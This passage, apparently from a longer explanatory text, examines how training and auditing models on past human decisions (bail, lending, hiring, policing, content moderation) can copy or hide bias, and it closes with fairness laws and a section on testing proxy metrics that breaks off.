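Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain each patient reported. They could have trained it to match radiologists' grades and reported how closely it did so, but it would then have learned to overlook whatever the radiologists overlooked.

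The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The network's only input was the X-ray, so much of the extra pain seems to come from something visible in the knee.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study as an example of using machine learning to remedy a disparity. The model might help doctors decide whom to consider for knee surgery. But reported pain is not the same as physical damage, and the study did not test whether patients with high predicted pain did better after an operation. It also did not identify which features of the X-ray the radiologists missed.

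### When outcomes exist only for those who were accepted

Sometimes the label is the right outcome, but the records include it only for some people. Researchers call such data selective labels. For example, let Y be whether a borrower repays, and let X be what the bank's records show about the applicant. The bank wants to know P(Y | X), but it has repayment data only for the applicants it accepted, so it can estimate only P(Y | X, accepted).

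These differ when the person who made the decision knew something that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. After talking to them, a loan officer judges that 60 have secure jobs and 40 don't. Of the first group 90% would repay, and of the second only 40%. The officer lends to the 60, so the records show a repayment rate of 90%. The rate for all 100 would be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

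A model trained on the records would predict a 90% chance of repayment for everyone with that file. If the bank relied on the model and dropped the interviews, its borrowers would default at three times the predicted rate. A test on old loans would not reveal this, because those loans also went only to people the officer accepted.

The bank might instead label everyone it refused as a bad risk. That fills the gap in the data, but it makes every refusal correct by definition. A model trained on these labels is again partly learning to match the officer's decisions.

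### What lenient and strict judges reveal

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in bail decisions. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, the decision was supposed to depend only on the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared.

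The researchers trained a model on records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. These defendants should have done better than predicted if the judges had good private reasons for releasing them, but 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% committed another crime.

Perhaps the judges knew the risk and were reluctant to jail people. To test this, the researchers used differences in strictness between judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges in the same court see similar groups of defendants.

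Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 fail to appear. If the strict judge jails everyone the lenient judge would jail plus ten more, those ten account for the four fewer failures. We can estimate that about 40% of them would have failed to appear, even though the strict judge never released them. If a model picks ten of the defendants the lenient judge released, and six of those ten failed to appear, the model is better than the strict judge at deciding whom else to jail.

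In New York, stricter judges did not jail only the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, the stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

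This comparison is persuasive because it relies on people whom some judge released. The paper's best-known results need a stronger assumption. In a simulation that ranked all defendants by predicted risk, failures to appear fell by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or 41.8% fewer people went to jail with no increase in failures to appear. The simulation released some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their behaviour from released defendants with similar records. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that weren't on file, the gains would be smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even when they assumed that such reasons mattered a great deal.

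*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used differences between judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if everyone were released. Suppose that among defendants of one race, judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% see misconduct rates of 10%, 13% and 16% among those they release. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 19%. With such estimates, the researchers could compare how an algorithm treats Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

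"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms" found that a machine-learning model recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct, though race was not among its inputs. The result relies on fitting a line to misconduct rates across judges with different release rates, then extending it to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The estimate could be wrong, since the true curve may bend beyond the observed range.

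### A model of the judges that beat the judges

Nothing so far implies that a model trained on past decisions must be worse than the people who made them. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using no data on how defendants behaved afterwards. They then simulated releasing the defendants with the highest predicted chance of release.

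The model that imitated the judges did much better than the real judges. When a judge departed from the model's prediction, something missing from the records must have influenced the decision, perhaps the defendant's appearance or the judge's bad mood. These departures seem to have made decisions worse on average, although economists often assume that such departures reflect useful private information.

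The earlier equation explains how this can happen. The model kept what the judges had in common and averaged out much of the random error e, which improved accuracy more than any loss of private knowledge reduced it. The St George's program also removed inconsistency, and it may have been better than the average assessor at judging academic promise. But neither the model nor the program removed biases shared by the people whose decisions it imitated.

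Bo Cowgill's hiring experiment comes closer to showing that a model can also undo some shared bias. A large technology company trained a model on its past evaluations of job applicants, and the experiment randomly varied whether the model or human screeners decided who got an interview. Candidates the model selected were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and receive an offer, 18% more likely to accept the offer, and more productive once they started work.

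The gains came mainly from unconventional candidates, such as people without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. The company's screeners had undervalued these candidates, but not consistently. Suppose the screeners rejected almost all candidates from less famous universities but occasionally interviewed one, perhaps because they were in a generous mood. If the ones they interviewed did well, the model could learn that the others were worth interviewing too.

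Random decisions can therefore act as small, accidental experiments. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) summarises Cowgill's finding that an algorithm can improve on human decisions if those decisions are noisy enough. If the screeners had rejected every candidate of a certain kind, the model would have had no successes of that kind to learn from. Similarly, in offline tests of click-through rate, a website could estimate how a story would do only if the old system had sometimes shown it.

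To show that the model was better, Cowgill compared outcomes for the people it chose with outcomes under the old process, rather than relying on its agreement with past decisions. Those outcomes included productivity, which is much closer to what an employer wants than a match with its previous screeners.

### How biased selection can reverse a bias

Rambachan and Roth go further and show that discrimination can make a model more favourable to the people who suffered it. Their main example is police searches. Officers search someone when

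E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

Here Y is 1 if the person is carrying something illegal, X is what the police record, and U is what the officer notices but doesn't record, such as nervous behaviour. R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The cost of a search is c, and the officers' bias is τ. The larger τ is, the less suspicion officers need before they search a Black person.

Suppose half the pedestrians with a given X look nervous, and 30% of these carry something illegal. The other half look calm, and 5% of them do. These figures are the same for Black and white people, so the true rate in both groups is 17.5%. The police search only nervous white people, but they search every Black person. The prediction for each group then depends on what the model learns:

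| What the model learns to predict | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds something, using searched people only | 17.5% | 30% |
| Whether the police search the person | 100% | 50% |
| Whether the police search and find something, using everyone | 17.5% | 15% |

The first model rates white people as riskier, because the only white people in the records are those who looked nervous. If the police used it to decide whom to search, they would search more white people. The second model copies the officers' bias. The third also makes Black people look riskier, because it treats everybody the police didn't search as innocent.

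Rambachan and Roth prove these results in general. As τ rises, the first kind of model becomes more favourable to Black pedestrians or stays the same, while the other two become less favourable or stay the same. The results also hold when officers make certain kinds of random error.

Similar reasoning applies to hiring. If a manager demands more of Black applicants, those who get the job will tend to be better than their recorded qualifications suggest. A model trained on employees' performance will then overestimate Black applicants and recommend more of them. If a manager instead sets a lower bar for one group, the model could underestimate its members.

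The researchers illustrated the theory with New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They used the officers' stated reasons for each stop as U and hid them from the final model. They then simulated different levels of bias by pretending that some searches had not happened. All three kinds of model changed in the direction the theory predicts. The pedestrians and search results were real, but the bias was artificial, so the test doesn't measure how a model would have treated people in New York.

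Bias reversal requires that the deciders know something useful that the records omit, and that they discriminate by requiring more or less evidence for one group. The outcome must also be recorded fairly. If officers plant evidence on Black suspects, or supervisors give Black employees undeservedly low ratings, the label is biased again. If the model can't use race or infer it from other data, the effect can go in either direction.

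Even when these conditions hold, the result may be unfair. In the example, the true risks are equal, so a model that rates white people as nearly twice as risky is wrong. Two errors may partly cancel out, but they won't necessarily be the same size.

### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

A company that has interviewed few people from a particular background may not know how good they are. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman study this problem in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using applications to a large American company. They compare ordinary models, which choose the applicants most likely to be hired, with one that also gives a bonus for uncertainty:

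score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the company has hired 200 of the 1,000 people it interviewed from familiar universities and 3 of the 20 from unfamiliar ones, so the predicted chances of being hired are 20% and 15%. If the bonus is one standard error, a measure of how uncertain each estimate is, the scores become about 21% and 23%, and the next interview goes to an applicant from an unfamiliar university. If these applicants do well, the company has found good people it would have missed, and if they do badly, the estimate becomes more certain and the bonus shrinks.

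Both kinds of model chose applicants with better estimated hiring rates than the company's screeners did. But the ordinary models selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the model with the bonus selected more. The ordinary models would have looked successful by the company's usual measure while collecting little new evidence about the people they passed over.

Being hired still depends on human judgment, since interviewers must approve of the applicant. It is a better label than the first screening decision if interviewers learn more about applicants than their résumés show, but it would include any bias in the interviews.

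### Which kind of error is it?

The cases differ mostly in the kind of mistakes the deciders made. If their mistakes are random, a model trained on their decisions can be more accurate than they are, and its disagreements with them are often improvements. If they share a bias and the model can identify the group it affects, the model will probably copy the bias. Many institutions make both kinds of mistake, so a model may make better decisions than theirs on average and still treat one group unfairly.

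Using a later outcome instead of the decision helps only if that outcome is measured fairly and known for enough of the people concerned. A bank whose loan officers differ in strictness can learn something about applicants whom most of them would refuse, because the more lenient officers approve some of these applicants. If every officer follows the same rule, the bank can't learn from more years of records whether the refused applicants would have repaid. It would have to lend to a few of them or find comparable people elsewhere.

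Experts may also use information that the model doesn't have. The judges' unrecorded impressions seem to have made bail decisions worse, but a doctor who notices that a patient looks pale may know something that isn't in the file. High agreement is a safer goal when independent evidence shows that the experts are usually right, and when their disagreements with the model come mostly from knowledge the model lacks.

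### Comparing language models with judges and recruiters

Researchers now compare language models' decisions with those of professionals, which may not be the right standard. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent (earlier rulings in similar cases).

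The judges responded to sympathy but not much to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. The researchers tried different instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. This is a failure if the aim is to predict what judges will do, but it may be an advantage if the aim is to apply the law in the same way to likeable and unlikeable defendants.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), shows the problem more clearly, using a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the answer the researchers considered legally correct every time, while federal judges did so about half the time. An evaluation that used those judges' decisions as its labels would therefore give GPT-5 a score of about 50%. The researchers defined correctness separately from the judges' decisions, although their definition is open to challenge because judges may have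 good reasons to depart from a rigid rule.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) measured retention as well as recruiters' decisions in a study of about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice system, and human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. With AI interviews, offers rose by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%. Offers measure whether recruiters approved of the applicants. Staying in the job is closer to what the employer wants, although a month is too short to establish whether somebody is good at the work.

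Agreement becomes even harder to interpret once people see a model's answer before they decide. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations shielded judges from blame if a defendant later committed a crime. The algorithm therefore caused some of the judges' agreement with it, so that agreement is not independent evidence that the algorithm was right.

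The cases where people still disagree can be informative if someone checks how they turned out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' decisions to override a bail algorithm with what the algorithm would have done. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. A model trained to agree with all the judges would learn from both groups, but it would be more useful for the court to find out what the 10% had noticed.

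## Fairness audits scored against biased records

Past decisions can also mislead people who are checking a model for fairness. Most fairness audits compare how a model treats different groups, and many of them use the recorded decisions to define who deserved what. Three criteria are common:

| Criterion | What has to be equal across groups | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | The share of people the model accepts | No |
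| Equalised odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | Yes |
| Calibration | The share of positive labels among people with the same score | Yes |

The true positive rate is the share of people labelled "qualified" whom the model accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of people labelled "unqualified" whom it accepts. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalised odds, requires only the true positive rate to be equal across groups. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have a positive label.

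*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that choosing one of these criteria means making an assumption about the labels. Equalised odds treats a difference in the labels as justifying a difference in decisions, while selection-rate parity does not, either because the labels may be wrong or because they reflect an injustice that nobody should repeat. If one group has a larger share of positive labels, a model generally can't satisfy any two of the three criteria at once. The main exception is a model that predicts every label correctly, which satisfies both equalised odds and calibration.

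### Why a perfect copy always passes

Let Y be the recorded decision, Ŷ the model's decision and G the person's group, with 1 standing for acceptance. If the model copies the records exactly, then Ŷ = Y, so for every group g

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) = 1

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 0, G = g) = 0

When a model that copies every past decision is scored against those decisions, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds. This holds however the decisions were made. If a panel judged group A on merit and tossed a coin for everyone in group B, a model that copied its decisions would still pass.

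Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each include 50 qualified people. A panel accepted all 50 in group A but only 30 of the 50 in group B, and it accepted nobody who was unqualified. An auditor who has only the panel's records then scores two models:

| | Copy of the panel | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the records | 100% | 90% |
| True positive rate on the records (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
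| False positive rate on the records (A, B) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 28.6% |
| Equalised odds on the records | Passes | Fails |
| Selection rate (A, B) | 50%, 30% | 50%, 50% |
| Qualified applicants accepted (A, B) | 100%, 60% | 100%, 100% |

Only the last row requires knowing who was really qualified. The correct model fails because it accepts 20 (28.6%) of the 70 people in group B whom the records list as unqualified. These are the 20 qualified people whom the panel rejected.

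A developer could make this correct model pass the audit in two ways, both of which would make it worse. One is to reject those 20 people again. The other is to accept 28.6% of the unqualified people in group A, about 14 of them, so that the false positive rates match.

The correct model also fails a calibration test on these records. All 50 people it accepts in group A have a positive label, but only 30 of the 50 it accepts in group B do, so it appears to overrate group B. By contrast, the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' illness was roughly calibrated for cost, the label it was built to predict.

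Models rarely copy their labels perfectly. A model that agrees with a panel 95% of the time, like the admissions program at St George's, could still fail equalised odds if most of its disagreements fell on one group. But if it passed, the auditor would learn only that the model had added little bias beyond what was already in the labels.

### What selection rates reveal

In the example, the copy's selection rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B, a ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The test doesn't use the panel's labels, so the panel's mistakes can't distort it.

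Suppose instead that only 30 people in group B were qualified and the panel judged everyone correctly. A correct model would accept 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so the auditor would see the same selection rates as before. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor needs evidence about how many people in each group were qualified.

Equal selection rates don't prove that a model is fair, either, because it could accept the wrong 50 people in group B. A biased model can also pass by favouring a group on one feature and penalising it on another, as Ferrara (2026) describes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. For instance, a hiring model might give women too much credit for a degree and too little for their years of experience, so that the overall rates match while individual women gain or lose unfairly. Ferrara's test checks whether a second model can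 predict people's groups from how much each feature contributed to each decision. If it can, the first model is treating the groups differently.

These comparisons are unreliable for small groups. If a company has ten applicants from one group, a single decision changes that group's selection rate by 10 percentage points. Ferrara therefore recommends using a statistical test rather than a fixed cut-off such as 0.8, and calculating the smallest disparity the test could detect in a group of that size. Otherwise an auditor may report a chance difference as bias, or treat a lack of data as evidence of fairness.

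### Metrics that preserve bias and metrics that don't

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness metric bias-preserving if a model that predicts every label correctly always satisfies it, and bias-transforming otherwise. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and calibration are bias-preserving, while selection-rate parity is bias-transforming.

They classify 13 of the 20 fairness metrics in a 2018 review as bias-preserving. A model that perfectly reproduces the recorded labels always satisfies 11 of these. It satisfies the other two if it can predict the labels without explicitly using a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

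England's 2020 A-level grades show how a system can succeed by this standard and still treat people badly. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted each school's grades to its past results. An excellent pupil at a school with weak past results could get a lower grade than they deserved. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as designed and would look reliable if judged by how well it reproduced historical trends. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions.

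Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union (EU) anti-discrimination law aims at substantive equality. Substantive equality requires addressing the disadvantages that some people start with, while formal equality requires only applying the same rule to everyone. The law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever uses the rule can justify it.

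Suppose a bank trains a model on its old loan decisions and checks it with equalised odds. A rejected applicant sues and shows that lenders have long treated her group worse. According to Wachter and colleagues, this could be enough for an initial case of discrimination, because the bank chose a metric that preserves the old pattern. The bank would then have to show that its method served a legitimate aim and that no less harmful method would do, which would be hard because it could have used a bias-transforming metric. However, a real court might want more evidence about the bank's own decisions.

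They prefer a conditional version of selection-rate parity. The bank would compare approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as salary, and would have to defend that choice. It could still choose a condition that hides a disparity, but others could challenge the choice if the bank published it.

Wachter and colleagues still consider bias-preserving metrics suitable for finding faults in a model, and for making decisions where the existing differences between groups are acceptable. They also warn that a lender who simply equalised approval rates might lend to people who couldn't repay. Some of those borrowers would go bankrupt, which could leave their group worse off.

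### Objections from lawyers

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three authors, concluded that EU law deliberately sets no fixed test for discrimination, because judges decide each case in its context. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* agrees that no single metric or threshold can establish that a system is legal, and adds that enforcing a metric can itself conflict with the law.

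In the two-group example, the developer of the copy could level down, equalising selection rates at 30% by rejecting 20 qualified people in group A. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that the disadvantaged group should get the advantages the other group already has. Using a lower cut-off for one group is also risky because it resembles a hiring quota, and the Court has accepted flexible quotas but not automatic ones.

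Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, object more broadly that fairness research relies too heavily on unequal outcomes as evidence of discrimination, when British law recognises that people can differ in ways that justify different decisions. The law also sometimes forbids decisions based on real differences. Until 2012, for example, European insurers could use sex to set premiums if their statistics supported it, but a court ruling ended the practice.

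Sargeant and Magnusson suggest paying more attention to a model's estimation error, which is the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities. Approving two groups for loans at different rates because their true chances of repaying differ is not the same as underestimating one group's chances. This distinction seems right, and comparing selection rates doesn't reveal it. But the lender doesn't know the true probabilities, and biased records will give it the wrong ones. The lender would therefore also have to check what it is predicting, and their framework includes a check on whether the prediction target is legitimate.

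### How little label bias can overturn a finding

If auditors can't correct the labels, they can at least calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the audit's result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) did this for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its defenders replied that the scores were calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest. Both sides used rearrest as the label, but an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does. In American surveys, white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people were more than twice as likely to be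 arrested for drug offences.

Fogliato and colleagues let α be the share of white defendants who reoffended but escaped arrest. Their records wrongly show that they did not reoffend. Here is an invented example of 1,000 white defendants. The records show that 600 did not reoffend, and the tool rated 138 of these as high-risk, so the false positive rate is 23%. Now suppose α = 0.05, which means that 50 of the 600 did reoffend:

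- If the tool rated all 50 as high-risk, the true false positive rate is (138 − 50) / (600 − 50) = 16%.
- If it rated none of them as high-risk, the true rate is 138 / (600 − 50) = 25.1%.

The truth could lie anywhere between these limits, and the records alone can't narrow the range.

Very few hidden reoffenders could overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and 20 hidden white reoffenders would be enough if they all had a score of 8. It would take 30 if no more than a tenth of the true reoffenders at any score could be hidden. In another test of calibration, the finding could fail with α at 4%, and would fail at about 7% however the hidden reoffenders were distributed.

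Label bias can also make a fair model appear unfair. In data on offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania, a risk model seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. This apparent overestimate would disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, had escaped arrest. In that case, a developer who lowered white offenders' scores to correct the model could introduce a bias.

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether COMPAS's unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending, as some people argue. They assumed that white defendants really reoffended as often as the records show for Black defendants, which requires α = 0.12. For most ways of distributing the unrecorded reoffenders, the differences in error rates became larger.

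A finding that these calculations show to be fragile may still be true. The figure of 20 hidden reoffenders assumes the worst case, in which all of them have the same score. The main analysis also assumes that there are no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible, but say the results are qualitatively the same without the second.

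An auditor can narrow the range with outside evidence. The limited research available suggests that unequal policing affects arrests for violent crime much less than drug arrests, so a finding based on violent rearrests should be more reliable. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) notes that researchers have tried this kind of sensitivity analysis on only a few datasets. It instead adds known amounts of label error to data and tests how well various correction methods work.

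### When a fairness constraint can repair biased labels

*Recovering from Biased Data* proves that, under some conditions, developers can recover the correct model from biased labels by training a model to satisfy equal opportunity, a fairness criterion.

Suppose the panel in the earlier example rejected 30 of the 50 qualified people in group B, chosen at random. A model can tell who is qualified, but nothing in the data distinguishes the 30 rejected people from the 20 accepted ones. Training looks for the model that makes the fewest errors on the records:

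| Model | Errors on the records | True positive rate on the records (A, B) | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all qualified people | 30 | 100%, 100% | Passes |
| Accepts qualified people in A and nobody in B | 20 | 100%, 0% | Fails |
| Accepts nobody | 70 | 0%, 0% | Passes |

Without a constraint, training would select the second model. The records are biased against most of group B's qualified applicants, and this model would reject all of them. Equal opportunity rules that model out. A model that rejects everyone in group B would also have to reject everyone in group A, which adds 50 errors. The correct model has the fewest errors of the models that satisfy the constraint.

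The constraint works because group A's reliable labels outweigh group B's unreliable ones. Let r be group B's share of the applicants and ν the probability that the panel rejected a qualified member of B. In this simple case, the general condition in *Recovering from Biased Data* reduces to

2rν < 1

Here 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the method works. If group B were more than five times as large as group A, accepting nobody would produce fewer errors than the correct model, and the method would fail.

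Equalised odds prevents the developer from recovering the correct model, even though it looks like a stricter safeguard. It requires both groups to have the same false positive rate. The correct model accepts 30 of the 80 people in group B whom the records list as unqualified, so its false positive rate against those records is 37.5% in group B and 0% in the other group.

Selection-rate parity would also recover the correct model in this example, but it fails if the records omit some people and mislabel others. Suppose half of group B's 50 qualified applicants are missing from the files. The correct model then accepts 25 of the group's remaining 75 applicants, or a third, compared with half of group A.

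The developer could also reweight the data by counting each of group B's acceptances four times. Group B has 20 recorded acceptances and 80 rejections, so this gives it the same balance as group A. Among B's qualified people, the acceptances then outweigh the rejections by 80 to 30, so the model learns to accept these people. But this correction can fail when the records have both kinds of fault.

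All these results depend on the two groups being equally qualified, which is often the point in dispute. They also require the panel's mistakes to be random among qualified people in group B. Suppose the panel instead rejected 30 of them because they had studied at evening classes, and the application form shows this. A model could then copy the panel exactly, make no errors on the records and satisfy equal opportunity, and training would produce that model.

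*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to other fairness criteria, kinds of bias and types of model. The proof still assumes, among other conditions, that the most accurate model satisfies the fairness criterion on the true data. A developer therefore needs an independent reason to believe that this is the case.

### Testing the labels themselves

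Auditors can test labels by having trusted reviewers rejudge some old cases without seeing the original decision or, if possible, the person's group. In the original two-group example, a random sample of 35 of the 70 people the panel rejected in group B should include about 10 who were qualified. A similar sample from group A should include none. Auditors could detect the panel's bias from this difference after reviewing a few dozen files.

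Facebook developed a more elaborate test for the people who label posts as bullying. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) explains that an expert in the company's rules also judges some of the posts, and Facebook treats the expert's answers as correct. The researchers think that simply comparing labellers' error rates on posts by different groups would be misleading.

Most posts are easy to judge. If labellers wrongly remove 10 harmless posts from each of two groups, and one group wrote 1,000 harmless posts while the other wrote 10,000, the false positive rates are 1% and 0.1%. The second group's rate is lower mostly because its members wrote more easy posts, such as birthday greetings. If Facebook had to equalise false negative rates, people could exploit the rule by flooding the site with obvious harassment. Labellers would catch it, which would lower the group's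 false negative rate and force Facebook to be more lenient with the group's other posts.

Bakalar and colleagues instead estimate how sure labellers need to be before they call a post bullying. They use signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which each post gives the labeller an impression of some strength, and the labeller reports the post if the impression exceeds a threshold t. Impressions of harmless posts follow a standard normal distribution, and impressions of bullying posts follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance d′. The researchers can calculate both numbers from the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR):

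t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If φ is the share of posts that are bullying, then the probability that a post exactly at the threshold is bullying is

1 / (1 + ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(−td′ + d′²/2))

This probability is the implied threshold. In an invented example, labellers have the same error rates for two groups, but one group posts more bullying:

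| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are bullying | 10% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| False negative rate | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Implied threshold | 33% | 4% |

Both groups have a t of 2 and a d′ of 3, so comparing error rates would reveal no problem. But labellers report a borderline post from group B when it has only a 4% chance of being bullying, and one from group A only when the chance is 33%. If wrongly removing a post is equally bad for both groups, and so is missing a case of bullying, these probability thresholds should be the same.

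The company might have a reason to want different thresholds, for instance because bullying by one group is more likely to lead to violence. Bakalar and colleagues want the people who set its policy to make that choice openly, because choosing a fairness metric could otherwise settle it implicitly.

The method has several weaknesses. If posts fall into three types (obviously harmless, obviously bullying and ambiguous), two bell curves won't fit them and the estimated threshold will be wrong. It is also hard to tell from the test whether a small d′ means that a group's posts are hard to judge or that labellers rush through them. If the expert shares the labellers' bias, labellers who copy the expert perfectly will pass. The paper also doesn't report results from Facebook's own labels.

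An audit may be able to find suspicious labels without an expert. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests one for image segmentation, in which people or software mark the part of a picture that shows an object, such as a patch of diseased skin. The audit estimates which groups' labels contain more errors and the direction of those errors. It also found an elevated error rate in a real collection of medical images with no artificially added bias.

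This works best when the bias affects only some of a group's labels, so that the wrong ones stand out. If every label in the group has the same fault, the data contain no evidence of it. The paper therefore treats the results as signs of possible bias rather than measurements of the true error rate, and recommends confirming them on a small set of carefully checked labels.

### What current rules measure

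New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor examine the tools every year. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The employer has to publish a summary of the audit.

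This audit needs no label, so a tool that perfectly copies a biased panel can't pass just by matching the panel's decisions. In the two-group example, the employer would have to publish a ratio of 0.6. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor doesn't have to find out whether the difference comes from the tool or from applicants' qualifications.

Few employers seem to publish these audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with a bad ratio therefore has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios may look better than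 the typical one.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The EU's AI Act focuses more on data than on selection rates. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that judge job applicants, borrowers and students. Their developers must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Having to state these assumptions could make a developer admit that a label records a panel's decisions and not applicants' ability. The Act doesn't specify a fairness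 metric or require anyone to judge old cases again.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for those groups. California rules in force since October 2025 apply existing employment discrimination law to automated systems, and courts can consider whether and how well an employer tested its system for bias. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 covering decisions such as hiring and lending, but lawmakers postponed it in 2025 and then considered proposals to replace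 it.

Texas prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under its law unequal effects alone don't prove intent. An applicant in group B could therefore use the 50% and 30% selection rates as evidence of a discriminatory effect in Illinois. In Texas, the applicant would also need evidence that somebody meant to discriminate.

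## How to test a proxy before and after relying on it

Courts may never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Companies that run websites usually have an easier problem, because they can observe the outcome for most of their users after waiting months. They can test a proxy on old experiments whose outcomes they now know.

### Why comparing users is the wrong test

Suppose a music service wants to know whether saving songs is a good proxy for staying subscribed. In its records, 82% of the people who save songs are still subscribed a year later, compared with 58% of those who don't.

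Free time could explain the whole difference. Suppose half the users have plenty of it. Of these, 80% save songs, and 90% stay subscribed whether or not they save any. Of the busy half, 20% save songs and 50% stay subscribed, again whether or not they save any. Saving songs has no effect on whether anyone stays, but users who save songs are more likely to have free time. If the service persuaded every user to save songs, 70% would stay subscribed, the same as before.

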